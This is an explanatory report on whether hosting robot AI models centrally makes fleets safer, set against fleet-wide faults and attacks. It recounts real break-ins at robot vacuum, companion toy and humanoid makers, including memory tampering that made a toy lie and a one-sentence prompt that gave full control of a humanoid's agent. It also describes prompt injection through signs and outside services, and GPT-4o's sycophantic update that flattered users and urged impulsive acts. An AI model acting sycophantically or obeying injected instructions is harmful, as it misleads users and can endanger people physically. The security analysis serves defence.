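# Whether centrally hosted robot AI is safer because flaws can be fixed on every robot at once

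## Where a robot's AI runs and who can change it

Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language use an AI model to turn those instructions and the pictures from their cameras into movements. The model can run on a computer inside the robot or in a data centre connected to the robot over a network. One data-centre model can serve every robot a company has in use, so the company can correct a dangerous flaw in all of them at once. But a bad correction or an intruder's orders can also reach every robot this way. Whether central hosting makes robots safer on balance depends on how often and how quickly each of these things happens, and how much damage follows.

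A hosted model runs on the provider's servers and sends its outputs to robots over a network. An on-device model runs on the robot, which stores its own copy. A fleet is all the robots that one provider or operator can reach. Most of the models at issue are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The kind that moves a robot, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in images and words and outputs numbers that drive the motors.

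### One instruction, three arrangements

In July 2026 Google DeepMind demonstrated Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, on Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2. Asked to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", the robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and set the can in its place (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model's successor that November.

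When the model is hosted, the robot sends the instruction and its latest camera images to a server. The server runs the model and returns a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The robot sends new images while it carries out the chunk, and the loop repeats until the task is done. The technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes this design for the first version of Google DeepMind's model. The large part of the model ran in the cloud and responded in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot's computer converted its output into movements. Going from camera image to action chunk took about 250 milliseconds. Later versions may divide the work differently.

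Running a robot's AI on a remote server leaves little time for network delay. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a two-armed robot whose model runs on a data-centre processor because it needs more computing power than the onboard hardware can provide. To issue ten rounds of control a second, the system has 100 milliseconds per round. The model uses 70 to 80 of them, and moving images locally takes at least another 1.5 to 3, which leaves roughly 17 to 28 milliseconds for the round trip to the server.

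Action chunks relax the limit. In the setup that *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) evaluates, the model outputs actions in chunks of 50, so the robot can keep moving smoothly while it waits for the next chunk. But the delay remains, and the last actions in a chunk are based on an old image of the room. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about a third of a metre in 250 milliseconds.

The delay is accepted mainly because of model size. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that many robot foundation models are too large to run fully on the robot and so depend on cloud computing. They give no count, but figures in *RoboECC* (2026) are consistent with this. It reports that real-time control requires more than 30 actions a second, while an unoptimised vision-language-action (VLA) model produces three to five.

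In the second arrangement, the robot runs the whole model itself. Google DeepMind released its first on-device version in June 2025 and the current one, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, alongside Gemini Robotics 2. The robot can pick up the watering can without an internet connection, and no data has to leave the house. However, the on-device model is less capable. According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), it generalises poorly to tasks unlike its training data and has difficulty controlling robots with many joints. Google DeepMind evaluated it mainly on two-armed robots that stand still. Apollo's walk to the shelves therefore falls outside its tested scope, and a robot already standing there would be a fairer case.

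The gap between on-device and hosted models is narrowing. On two kinds of robot that were new to it, the on-device model reached success rates of 53.3% and 75.6% with the most training data, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for its predecessor. Model size is a reason to host robot AI centrally today, but that may change as on-device models improve.

In the third arrangement, a planner on a server turns the instruction into steps (go to the table, pick up the can, go to the shelf, put it in the green bin), and a smaller model on the robot carries out each one. Google DeepMind sells access to a planner of this kind, which Hansen and Xu (2026) describe in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Developers reach it over the internet. It plans a task, leaves the movements to whatever VLA the developer has connected, and monitors the video feed to judge when a step is complete.

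*ABot-N0* (2026) runs its planner on a cloud server with a powerful graphics processor. Its navigation model and motor controller run on a small computer in the robot, so the robot can still find its way and avoid obstacles when the network fails. The builders had to compress the on-board model, which reduced its performance by 3% and left it running twice a second. In *ForeAct* (2026), the server sends back a written sub-task and a generated picture of how the scene should look once it is done, and a local VLA works towards that picture.

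The split matters for safety because the two parts fail differently. Hansen and Xu found that the planner halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. But a planner on a server can halt a robot only while the two are connected. This may be one reason Google DeepMind recommends several layers for its on-device model: a reasoning model for judgements about meaning, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms in the hardware.

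Splitting a robot's work between two models does not determine where either model runs. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in which one Gemini model tracked the task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands, with a 96% success rate. In principle, both models could run on the same server, or neither could run on a server at all.

Other designs blur the categories further. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) alternates between calls to a cloud model and a tiny predictor on the robot that guesses the next movements. On a ping-pong task, this cut the cloud calls per successful attempt from about 17 to about 5. However, correcting the cloud model would not change the local predictor or fix any flaw in it. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) considers a server inside the factory that runs the models for many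 robots. With 24 robots per model, a cloud server's rate of meeting response deadlines was 18.4% to 23.6% lower than the on-site server's, depending on the hardware. An on-site server also lets the factory's owner alter every robot in the building at once, while the model's developer may have no access to it.

### Three channels to the fleet

A central channel is any path by which one party can reach every robot in a fleet. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in four layers, the top one containing update systems, cloud training and the data links between a fleet and its shared models. Three different things can be sent to robots from this top layer, and it helps to consider them separately when assessing hosting.

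If at least part of a robot's AI model runs on a server, the server returns model outputs, which are movements or plan steps, while the robot works. Replacing the model on the server is a server-side change, meaning that it takes effect without installing anything on the robot. The next output each robot receives comes from the new model.

Commands are orders that the robot's software can already carry out, such as stopping, returning to the charger, or handing control to a remote operator. A robot can accept them no matter where its model runs.

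A software update replaces software stored on the robot. An update delivered over a network is called an over-the-air update. To receive one, each robot has to be switched on and connected, and it has to install the update successfully. The new software stays on the robot even if the robot later loses its connection.

An on-device model that accepts over-the-air updates still has a central channel, because the provider can send the same new copy, including any mistake in it, to every robot it has sold. A robot lacks a central channel only if it accepts neither remote commands nor remote updates, and its flaws can then be fixed only in person. The terms "cloud" and "on-device" therefore cover at least five cases.

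| Arrangement | What the robot needs from a server while it works | How a corrected model reaches the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Movements, several times a second | Server-side change |
| Split | Plan steps | Server-side change for the planner, over-the-air update for the motor model |
| Server on the owner's site | Movements, over a local network | The owner or a contractor changes each site's server |
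| On-device model with remote updates | Nothing | Over-the-air update, robot by robot |
| On-device model without remote updates | Nothing | A technician's visit, or the owner returns the robot |

The channels also differ in what an outsider gains by taking control of them. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) review 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots. They note that a compromised cloud service can alter the information a model receives and so influence what the robot does.

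### Repair, withdrawal and restriction

Sinha and colleagues' example of the common sense a household robot needs is knowing not to leave plastic on a stove. Suppose the watering can is plastic, the green bin is full, and the model tends to put things down on the nearest flat surface. The provider learns that in some kitchens this surface is a hot stove, and it can respond in three ways.

Repairing the model would let the robot recognise a stove and choose somewhere else. Somebody has to find the cause, correct it and check that the correction has not broken something else. Central hosting does not obviously shorten that work, but it does shorten the last step, delivering the correction to the robots.

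The provider can withdraw the model by switching it off or by rolling it back to an earlier version that lacks the flaw. A hosted model is easy to switch off at the server, but every robot in the fleet then loses it at the same moment, some in the middle of a task. What happens next depends on the software and hardware on board. To withdraw an on-device model, the provider needs a command that the robot will accept, an update, or the owner's cooperation.

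The provider can also restrict what robots may do or where they may operate, without repairing the underlying flaw. For example, it might bar them from carrying objects in kitchens. It can enforce this rule on the server by filtering a hosted model's outputs, but has to send it as a command or an update to robots that run the model on-device. The great advantage of a restriction is that the provider can impose it before anyone understands the flaw's cause, but it protects people only from the dangers it covers. The kitchen rule wouldn't stop a robot from putting a plastic can on a space heater in the living room.

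Companies may describe any of the three as a fix, but the difference matters for the hosting argument. If a fleet stopped driving into floods because its operator suspended service in the rain, that is evidence that the operator can restrict the fleet quickly and little evidence that it can repair the flaw quickly.

### Two meanings of "safer"

One arrangement can be safer than another because it causes less harm on average or because its worst day is less bad, and it can be safer in one sense but not the other. In an imaginary fleet of 10,000 household robots with on-device models and slow updates, scattered accidents injure about 20 people a year, and never many more than that. With a hosted model, quick corrections reduce the figure to 5, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a bad change injures 2,000 people in one afternoon. The expected number of injuries under hosting is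 5 plus 2,000 ÷ 1,000, or 7 a year, so hosting is much safer on average but far more dangerous on its worst day.

Either sense of "safer" can be reasonable, depending on who is judging. A regulator who counts injuries over many years and many fleets has reason to care about the average, while a city whose hospitals could not treat 2,000 people at once has reason to care about the risk of that many injuries in one afternoon.

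Harm here includes injury, property damage and invasion of privacy, whether caused by an accident or an attack. Engineers traditionally put accidents under "safety" and attacks under "security". Feng and colleagues argue that in robots the two often have the same result, as when a deliberately aimed laser or an unlucky reflection keeps a sensor from detecting an obstacle and the robot hits it.

### Where the evidence comes from

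Both sides rely on evidence from related systems. The most direct evidence would be a fault in a hosted foundation model that physically hurt people across a whole fleet, or a record of many such faults that providers caught in time. Foundation models for robots are new products. In July 2026, Google DeepMind offered its two action models only to early-access partners. The Mercedes-Benz trial was a proof of concept, and 宋 notes that the companies did not disclose how long it ran or how many attempts it included. Much of the safety research also concerns future systems. Sinha and colleagues say they deliberately discuss notional systems and their risks.

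The related systems are robot vacuums, internet-connected toys, humanoids already on sale, and robotaxis. Their makers or operators manage them centrally, and they have led to vulnerability reports, outages, recalls and some injuries, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Not all of them run a hosted model. A robot vacuum that accepts a stranger's commands is good evidence of how far a command channel reaches, but weak evidence about faults in a model. Robotaxis keep their driving software in the vehicle. Feng and colleagues describe such platforms as using the cloud for maps, fleet data, remote diagnostics and over-the-air updates. A robotaxi recall is therefore direct evidence about updates and restrictions, but applies to hosted models only by analogy.

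## Why central hosting may be safer

Nobody can test a household robot in every kitchen before selling it, so some flaws will be found only once people are using it. The case for central hosting is that the provider can still respond to them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that many safety procedures for advanced AI assume that the developer can limit who uses a model, watch how they use it and roll back a release. A developer can do these things while it keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers, but not once it publishes them.

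### What a provider can change on its servers

Between one request from a robot and the next, the provider can switch the model that replies, change the standing instructions and filters, or stop replies to one customer or all customers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) gives a similar list for hosted models in general.

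The provider of a centrally hosted model can redirect requests for it to a different model. On October 8, 2026, Google replaced two of its general-purpose models and began routing requests for them to newer ones, according to the change log for its Gemini API, which developers' software uses to access its models. A robot that had been using one of the old models as its planner would have received its next plan from a newer model. Its motor software would still have had to carry out that plan, and the robot's builders might have tuned that software to how the old model phrased steps.

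Providers can change a model's standing instructions faster than they can change the model itself. They put these instructions, called a system prompt, before every request and can edit them at any time. A new line telling the model never to set anything on a stove would apply from the next request. But the line would not make the model better at recognizing stoves, so a model that mistakes a glass hob for a worktop would still put the plastic can there. The robot's cameras would also still need to capture the hob in the picture they send.

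A filter separately checks what goes into a model or comes out of it, and can reject a dangerous instruction or hold back a dangerous plan. Filters should be easiest to build for a planner that outputs text, such as the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). A program can search a written plan for the word "stove", but would struggle to find a stove in a list of joint angles. Models can also do some of this checking themselves. An earlier version of the same planner was better than its predecessor at refusing plans that break physical limits, such as the weight a robot can carry, according to Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*.

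The robot has to handle whatever happens between two replies from the model. It needs its own way of detecting people and stopping because, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the stop a model triggers when someone comes near is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature.

The provider can also cut off a single customer, or a single robot if each has its own key (a secret code sent with every request). Google already refuses requests whose keys carry no restrictions, according to its developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reports that in January 2025, OpenAI cut off an engineer who had built a robotic rifle that aimed and fired in response to ChatGPT. But the engineer still had the rifle and its motors, and could have tried connecting them to another company's model.

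Kumma, a talking teddy bear that runs on hosted models, was open to the same workaround. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had talked in depth about sexual matters and explained how to find and light matches. OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). But customers could use a web page to choose which company's model Kumma ran on. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that in PIRG's tests OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced the sexual material, while a model from another company, Mistral, had given the tips on matches, knives and pills. Suspending FoloToy's access to OpenAI did nothing about the Mistral model. By the end of the month, the page offered two newer OpenAI models, so the suspension had apparently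 ended. FoloToy said that it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safeguards.

Finally, the provider can withdraw a model from everyone. Google announced on April 14, 2026, that it would shut down Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and did so on April 30. According to Google Cloud, a request that names a retired model typically gets a 404 ("not found") error. A robot that requested a plan would get this error instead, and its own software would have to determine its next action. Google was replacing the model with a newer version and gave 16 days' notice for developers' convenience, so this shutdown doesn't show how quickly Google could act in an emergency.

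### No installation, and one known version

Owners don't have to install anything when a model is changed on a central server. Boston Dynamics promotes this as a convenience to customers of Spot, a four-legged robot that patrols industrial sites and photographs equipment. Models on a server check the photographs for problems such as spills and damaged conveyor belts. Boston Dynamics says it updates these models without customers having to update their own software or schedule downtime. By April 8, 2026, it had moved every enrolled customer to models based on Google's Gemini. These models interpret photographs and do not control Spot's legs, so a bad update would be more likely to cause a missed spill than a fall.

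Central hosting improves safety by fixing robots whose owners would never have installed the update. A host can roll out a fix to everyone, as Tse and colleagues point out, while a fix to published weights works only if the developers who build on them adopt it. If the owners of a tenth of 10,000 household robots ignore an update that corrects the stove flaw, 1,000 robots will keep putting plastic on hot stoves.

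However, this compares hosting with updates that somebody has to approve. A manufacturer can also make robots with on-device models install updates automatically overnight. Hosting then fixes a flaw sooner only by the time the update takes to arrive, which may be a day for a robot in daily use and months for one in storage. The flaw poses little risk while the robot is in storage.

When the model is hosted centrally, the provider also knows which model each robot is using. After an accident, engineers can run the same images through the same model to look for the cause. They also have fewer versions to test than they would if owners had skipped different updates. Models that other developers have adapted are even harder to track, and Tse and colleagues warn that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the developer means no harm and uses ordinary data.

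But the people who build or own a robot do not automatically know what the provider knows. Google offers model names ending in "latest" that point to the newest version, and in January 2026 it switched two of them to newer models. A robot that uses one of these names could start running a model its builder had never tested. Knowing the model's version is also not enough to predict how a particular robot will behave with it, since Google DeepMind says it has not tested its models on every make of robot. So the benefit is largest when one company makes both the model and the robot, or when the model's provider and the robot's maker agree on each change in advance.

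### Learning from one robot's mistake

If one robot melts a watering can on a stove, its AI provider can use images of the accident to help keep every other robot from repeating it. With a hosted model, those images have already passed through the provider's servers, although the provider may not have kept them. Boston Dynamics improves its hosted models using Spot's most common and valuable inspections, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update*. Customers must share their data to get access to these models.

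A model on a server can also monitor a fleet as it works. Avride runs hundreds of delivery robots on city pavements, and *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), by the company's head of autonomous delivery, describes how it supervises them. The robots drive themselves using onboard computers. Every few seconds, each one blurs any faces and number plates in a camera snapshot and sends the image to a vision-language model in the cloud, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. A detailed prompt specifies which unusual or sensitive situations to look for, such as a crime scene or freshly laid cement. If the model finds one, it alerts a human assistant, who can check the robot's live video and make sure the robot keeps clear.

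This arrangement makes it easy to apply a lesson from one robot to all of them. If a robot rolled into wet cement and the prompt did not mention that hazard, Avride could add a sentence to the prompt, and the model would apply it to every robot's next snapshot. But the snapshots are too far apart to prevent a sudden collision. Nefedov mentions an interval of five seconds, in which a robot moving at walking pace covers about 7 metres. The model is useful for hazards that last a while, but the robot itself has to react to a child running across its path.

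The assistants' time limits the system too. If 300 robots each raised one alert an hour and each alert took two minutes to review, ten assistants would be busy all the time. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots that ask for help too readily can overwhelm operators and cause delays. Nefedov calls Avride's system exceptionally accurate, but gives no figures for false alarms or missed dangers.

Avride's example supports central hosting for a model that monitors robots, but not for one that drives them. Nefedov says that steering from the cloud would make the robots depend on the connection and add delays that compromise safety. Avride also plans to move the monitoring model onto the robots once it fits. Avride could still collect reports from the whole fleet after that, but it would have to update each robot to change what the model looks for.

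### Withdrawal, and copies that nobody can recall

A provider can switch off a hosted model, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, no one can roll back every copy or ensure that every copy gets safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). When OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, it acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers might retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Tse and colleagues describe publication as a one-way step, since a company can publish a closed model later but cannot undo publication.

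Most of this evidence concerns models whose weights were published. A manufacturer that keeps an on-device model's weights private can still withdraw the model through updates. It can also limit the model's spread by giving it only to selected testers, as Google DeepMind has done with its current on-device model. However, somebody could extract the weights from a robot. Central hosting reduces this risk but does not remove it, because thieves can also steal weights from a data centre. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), once weights are leaked or published, the developer can no longer shut down systems that others build with them.

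The power to withdraw a model adds most to safety when the person in control of the robot would refuse a fix. This makes it more useful against deliberate misuse than against accidents. Someone whose robot leaves plastic on the stove will usually be glad of a corrected model, but someone who wants a robot to hurt people will, if the model is stored on the robot, keep the old copy and disconnect the robot from the network.

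### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these powers in April 2025, when it withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in more detail what went wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had caused the problem in combination. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been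 limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It then monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong.

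Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully be finished for paying users later that day, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

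OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the fault, and up to two more to remove it completely. Users did not have to install anything, and the change to the system prompt gave them some protection before the rollback began. This is good evidence that a provider can quickly withdraw a hosted model from a very large number of people. However, a server-side change can take a day to reach everyone, although once it reaches a user it takes effect at their next request.

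A robot provider could use the same two steps if it had kept an earlier version that still worked with its robots. But a delay would have different consequences, because a robot acts by itself. Bad advice from a chatbot can do lasting harm, but usually a person has to act on it first, and some people will decide not to. Sinha and colleagues note that attacks on a robot's cloud connection can have immediate and irreversible physical consequences, and the same is true of a faulty model. Rolling back the model that left a can on a hot stove prevents another such fire, but it doesn't undo the damage from the first.

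Robot providers may also take longer to notice a fault, because they have fewer users to learn from. If a flaw causes one accident per million robot-days, a fleet of 10,000 robots will have an accident about once every 100 days. Engineers could easily mistake the first accident for bad luck. Owners' ratings might also mislead them, since an owner may give a robot a thumbs-up for clearing the worktop quickly without having seen whether it does so safely when the stove is on.

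### Unnoticed faults and interrupted tasks

However, a provider cannot fix a fault it hasn't noticed. PIRG, an outside group, reported Kumma's dangerous answers, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without testing for the behaviour that turned out to be a problem. If a flaw goes unnoticed for six months, repairing it in an hour rather than a week makes little difference.

Central hosting speeds up repairs only for flaws that someone has noticed, but an unnoticed flaw stays in an on-device model too. Hosting may also help the provider notice flaws sooner, because the provider already receives the robots' images and can search them for signs of trouble. The provider has to know roughly what to search for, though, and if it never looks at the images, hosting speeds up repairs only for flaws that other people report.

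Another objection is that withdrawing a model in the middle of a task can itself hurt someone. If a robot is carrying a pan of boiling water across a kitchen when its provider discovers the stove flaw, letting the flawed model finish would probably be safer than cutting it off. The provider could let each robot finish its current task but accept no new ones, which would leave the flaw in place for a few more minutes. Or it could switch the robot to an earlier version of the model, but that version would need to know what the robot had already done. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a container whose lid the robot loosened earlier, which makes some ways of picking it up unsafe. A replacement model without that information might grip the lid.

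A robot that depends on a server already needs safe fallback behaviour of its own, because networks fail. If it cannot put down a pan safely without its hosted model, it is dangerous even if the model is never withdrawn. Withdrawing the model does, however, make the whole fleet rely on that fallback behaviour at the same moment.

Google currently leaves much of this work to its customers. Its developer guide makes them responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe. The model card for its hosted planner tells them not to use the planner for safety-critical work, including in settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Carrying boiling water through a family kitchen seems to be such a case.

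## Why central hosting may be more dangerous

The server that lets a provider correct 10,000 robots at once can also spread a mistake or an attack to all of them. Providers usually want to undo their mistakes as soon as they notice them, but an attacker can hide a change, time it for when most owners are cooking, and try to stop the provider from reversing it.

### What an attacker gains from a central server

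If robots accept no remote commands or updates, an attacker has to get to them one by one. At an hour each, 10,000 robots would take one person about five years of full-time work. Breaking into a server might take months, but it need not take longer when the server directs 10,000 robots than when it directs 100. Large fleets are therefore more tempting targets, although their providers can also afford better security.

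In *What an accidental hack of robot vacuums can teach us*, Hengesbaugh suggests that criminals with such access could demand a ransom from a manufacturer by threatening its customers, for example by turning off their thermostats in winter, and that a hostile state could use the same access for sabotage. Hengesbaugh cites no actual case of either.

Central hosting probably makes a break-in at the server worse, although many robots with on-device models also take commands from a server and share some of the danger. An intruder who controls only a command channel can give only the orders that the robot's software accepts, such as "clean the kitchen" for a robot vacuum. A hosted vision-language-action model sends the movements themselves, so an intruder who replaced its outputs could attempt anything that the motors can do and the onboard safety limits don't prevent. The model also needs a steady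 supply of camera images, which an intruder could watch. An owner who hears of the attack can't disconnect the robot without losing the use of it.

The three cases below come from products already on sale. In none of them did anyone take over a hosted model that moves robots.

### DJI Romo: one credential, thousands of vacuums

Early in 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted its token, a secret code that proved he owned the vacuum. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

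DJI's servers had checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer, but not that he owned the robots he asked about. Encryption could not make up for the missing check, because it keeps outsiders from reading messages between a robot and a server, and the servers were treating Azdoufal as someone entitled to read them.

Azdoufal demonstrated the access to a reporter from The Verge, whose article is available as a repost, Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages, including information about which rooms the vacuums were cleaning and what obstacles they had met. The reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's Romo. From another country, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the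 home.

The evidence that Azdoufal could control other people's vacuums is weaker. He says he could steer them and use their cameras and microphones, and that he tested this with a friend. DJI had restricted that access by the time of the demonstration, and he could not drive the colleague's vacuum or see through its camera. The live video he showed came from his own Romo. DJI has acknowledged that the flaw could in theory have exposed live video from other people's homes.

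DJI says it found the problem itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. It released a first fix on February 8, but this did not reach all its servers, and it completed a second on February 10. The company had told The Verge that the issue was resolved, but about half an hour later the reporter saw thousands of vacuums still reporting to Azdoufal's laptop. By the next morning, Azdoufal could not reach any of them, including his own. Owners did not have to install anything.

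DJI initially said that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with a handful of possible exceptions. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* reported no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DJI paid Azdoufal $30,000, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026).

A Romo with all its AI models on board would have been just as exposed to this flaw, because the vacuums connect to DJI's servers partly so that owners can use a phone app away from home. The case counts against hosted models only because they can't work without a central channel.

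Other companies have made similar errors. Anyone who took the certificate from one Shark vacuum could command others in the same cloud region, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Pudu, a Chinese company, makes robots that carry food in restaurants and medicine in hospitals. For weeks, it ignored warnings about a flaw across its fleet, according to bobdahacker's *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*. Pudu replied only after the researcher had alerted its clients, and then fixed everything within two days.

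### Eiliko: false memories in a talking toy

Eiliko is a small companion robot that talks using a large language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises The Verge's October 2026 investigation of the robot's maker, Energize Lab. Azdoufal, the same researcher, had gained access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet of 68,000 robots. The company's service had also built profiles of the people who talked to the robots, including more than 31,000 children.

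To test the claim, a reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Within minutes Azdoufal had the full transcript. He then changed the toy's memory and how its language model responded. The toy started calling the reporter Martha, told a false story about a car crash that had killed both parents, and insisted that the Earth is flat.

Some safeguards still worked. The toy warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car, and when asked whether vaccines cause autism, it replied that it was still learning about that. This may be because Azdoufal had changed only what the model read before each answer, not the caution it had learned in training. But in a later test, the toy gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

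Azdoufal said that an attacker could make the same change to the whole fleet at once. He had shown that he could read data from about 68,000 robots and alter one. The rest could plausibly have been altered too, but no responsible researcher could have proved this by trying it. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data, so there is no company account of whether or when it fixed the flaw.

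Of the three cases, this one comes closest to an attack on a hosted model. Eiliko's model probably runs on a server, and the changes took effect through the company's online service. The toy could do harm mainly by talking, but a household robot with the same weakness could do physical damage. An attacker might add a note to its memory that the black surface beside the sink is a shelf. That surface is actually the stove, so the robot would leave the plastic watering can on it. Engineers who tested the model without that household's memory would find nothing wrong.

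### Unitree: a path to any connected humanoid

The Chinese company Unitree makes the G1, a humanoid robot. In December 2025, security researchers Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented their work on it at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. According to the conference schedule, they used a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. By the researchers' count, Unitree had sold more than 50,000.

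*Skynet Starter Kit* describes how Qu, Xu and Xiao combined the cloud flaw with a weakness in the robot's AI agent, the program that turns spoken or written requests into actions. They used a single sentence to get the agent to run commands with full control of the robot's operating system. Together, the two weaknesses gave them access to the live camera picture, speaker and operating system of any connected Unitree robot, which is a broader claim than the one in the schedule.

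The demonstrations showed less than this, since they did not involve a large number of robots. Heise's *39C3* describes a recording in which the researchers controlled a G1 through a flaw in its radio link, and another in which a modified G1 punched a test dummy when someone said a codeword. Heise describes coordinating thousands of hijacked robots as a theoretical possibility. The claim about every connected G1 therefore seems to rest on how the shared service works, which is a reasonable basis, rather than on a test.

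Unitree replied that it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware. Neither Heise nor the researchers' summary reports a reply or a repair date for the cloud flaw. An attacker must be nearby to exploit the radio flaw, but it may last as long as the robots do. A cloud flaw can expose the whole fleet, though the company can often repair it on its own servers. Unitree did this in 2026 with a different flaw, which had let its cloud give out a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company added the check between July and early August. For that attack, the attacker also had to be within Bluetooth range and exploit flaws in the robot's own software.

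Repairing the server may not be enough if an intruder has already changed the robots. In April 2025, Unitree said that hackers had obtained the management key of another company's cloud service and used it to modify data and programs on customers' machines, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree said its newer models, including its humanoids, were unaffected. Replacing a stolen key keeps intruders from using it again, but someone still has to restore any programs they altered. DJI's flaw was easier to recover from because closing it ended Azdoufal's access to every vacuum and there is no sign that he had changed their software.

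Some people worry more about the company that holds the key than about thieves. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the Unitree vulnerability an intentional breach of national security, while Unitree says someone stole the key. But an employee of the provider, or a government with power over it, would not need a flaw to gain access. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre made this point about DJI, telling The Verge that keeping data on a server in the United States does not prevent employees in China from reading it.

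### Which weak points reach the whole fleet

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces how an attack could travel through a robot that a hosted language model directs. The design it studies is the split arrangement with an extra server, located near the robot, between the robot and the hosted model. A person types a task, and the server combines it with a description of what the cameras see and sends both to the model, which returns a plan. The server turns the plan into commands and sends them to the robot over a wireless link.

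The paper identifies six places where information enters or leaves a protected part of the system: the user's screen, the connection to the hosted model, an external camera, outside services such as websites, the wireless link, and the robot's contact with its surroundings. It treats the hosted model as an untrusted adviser, so the rest of the system should never assume that the model's plans are safe.

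Three of the routes the paper traces end in dangerous movement. In the first, a malicious request becomes a plan and then a command with no independent check of what the plan means. In the second, the system mistakes something in the camera's view for an instruction, as when a robot obeys words on a sign. In the third, the hosted model itself gets false information from an outside service, and the robot's builder may have no chance to inspect that information before it is used.

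The analysis covers a single robot and leaves out attacks on the model's training and attackers who already have privileged access to the system. Judging the danger to a fleet requires identifying which of these points many robots share, and adding the command and update servers involved in the incidents.

| Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker can change | Robots within reach |
|---|---|---|
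| The hosted model, its instructions or its filters | Plans or movements | Every robot that uses the model, possibly from several makers |
| The provider's command server | Orders to robots, and access to their data | Every robot that obeys the server |
| The update server | Software stored on robots | Every robot that installs the update |
| An outside service that the hosted model consults | Information behind a plan | Every robot whose task leads the model to that service |
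| A server on the owner's site | Plans and commands | The robots on that site |
| The wireless link | Commands and images on their way | Usually one robot, or those within radio range |
| One user's account | Tasks | The robots on that account |
| An object or sign in the room | What the model sees | The robots that see it |

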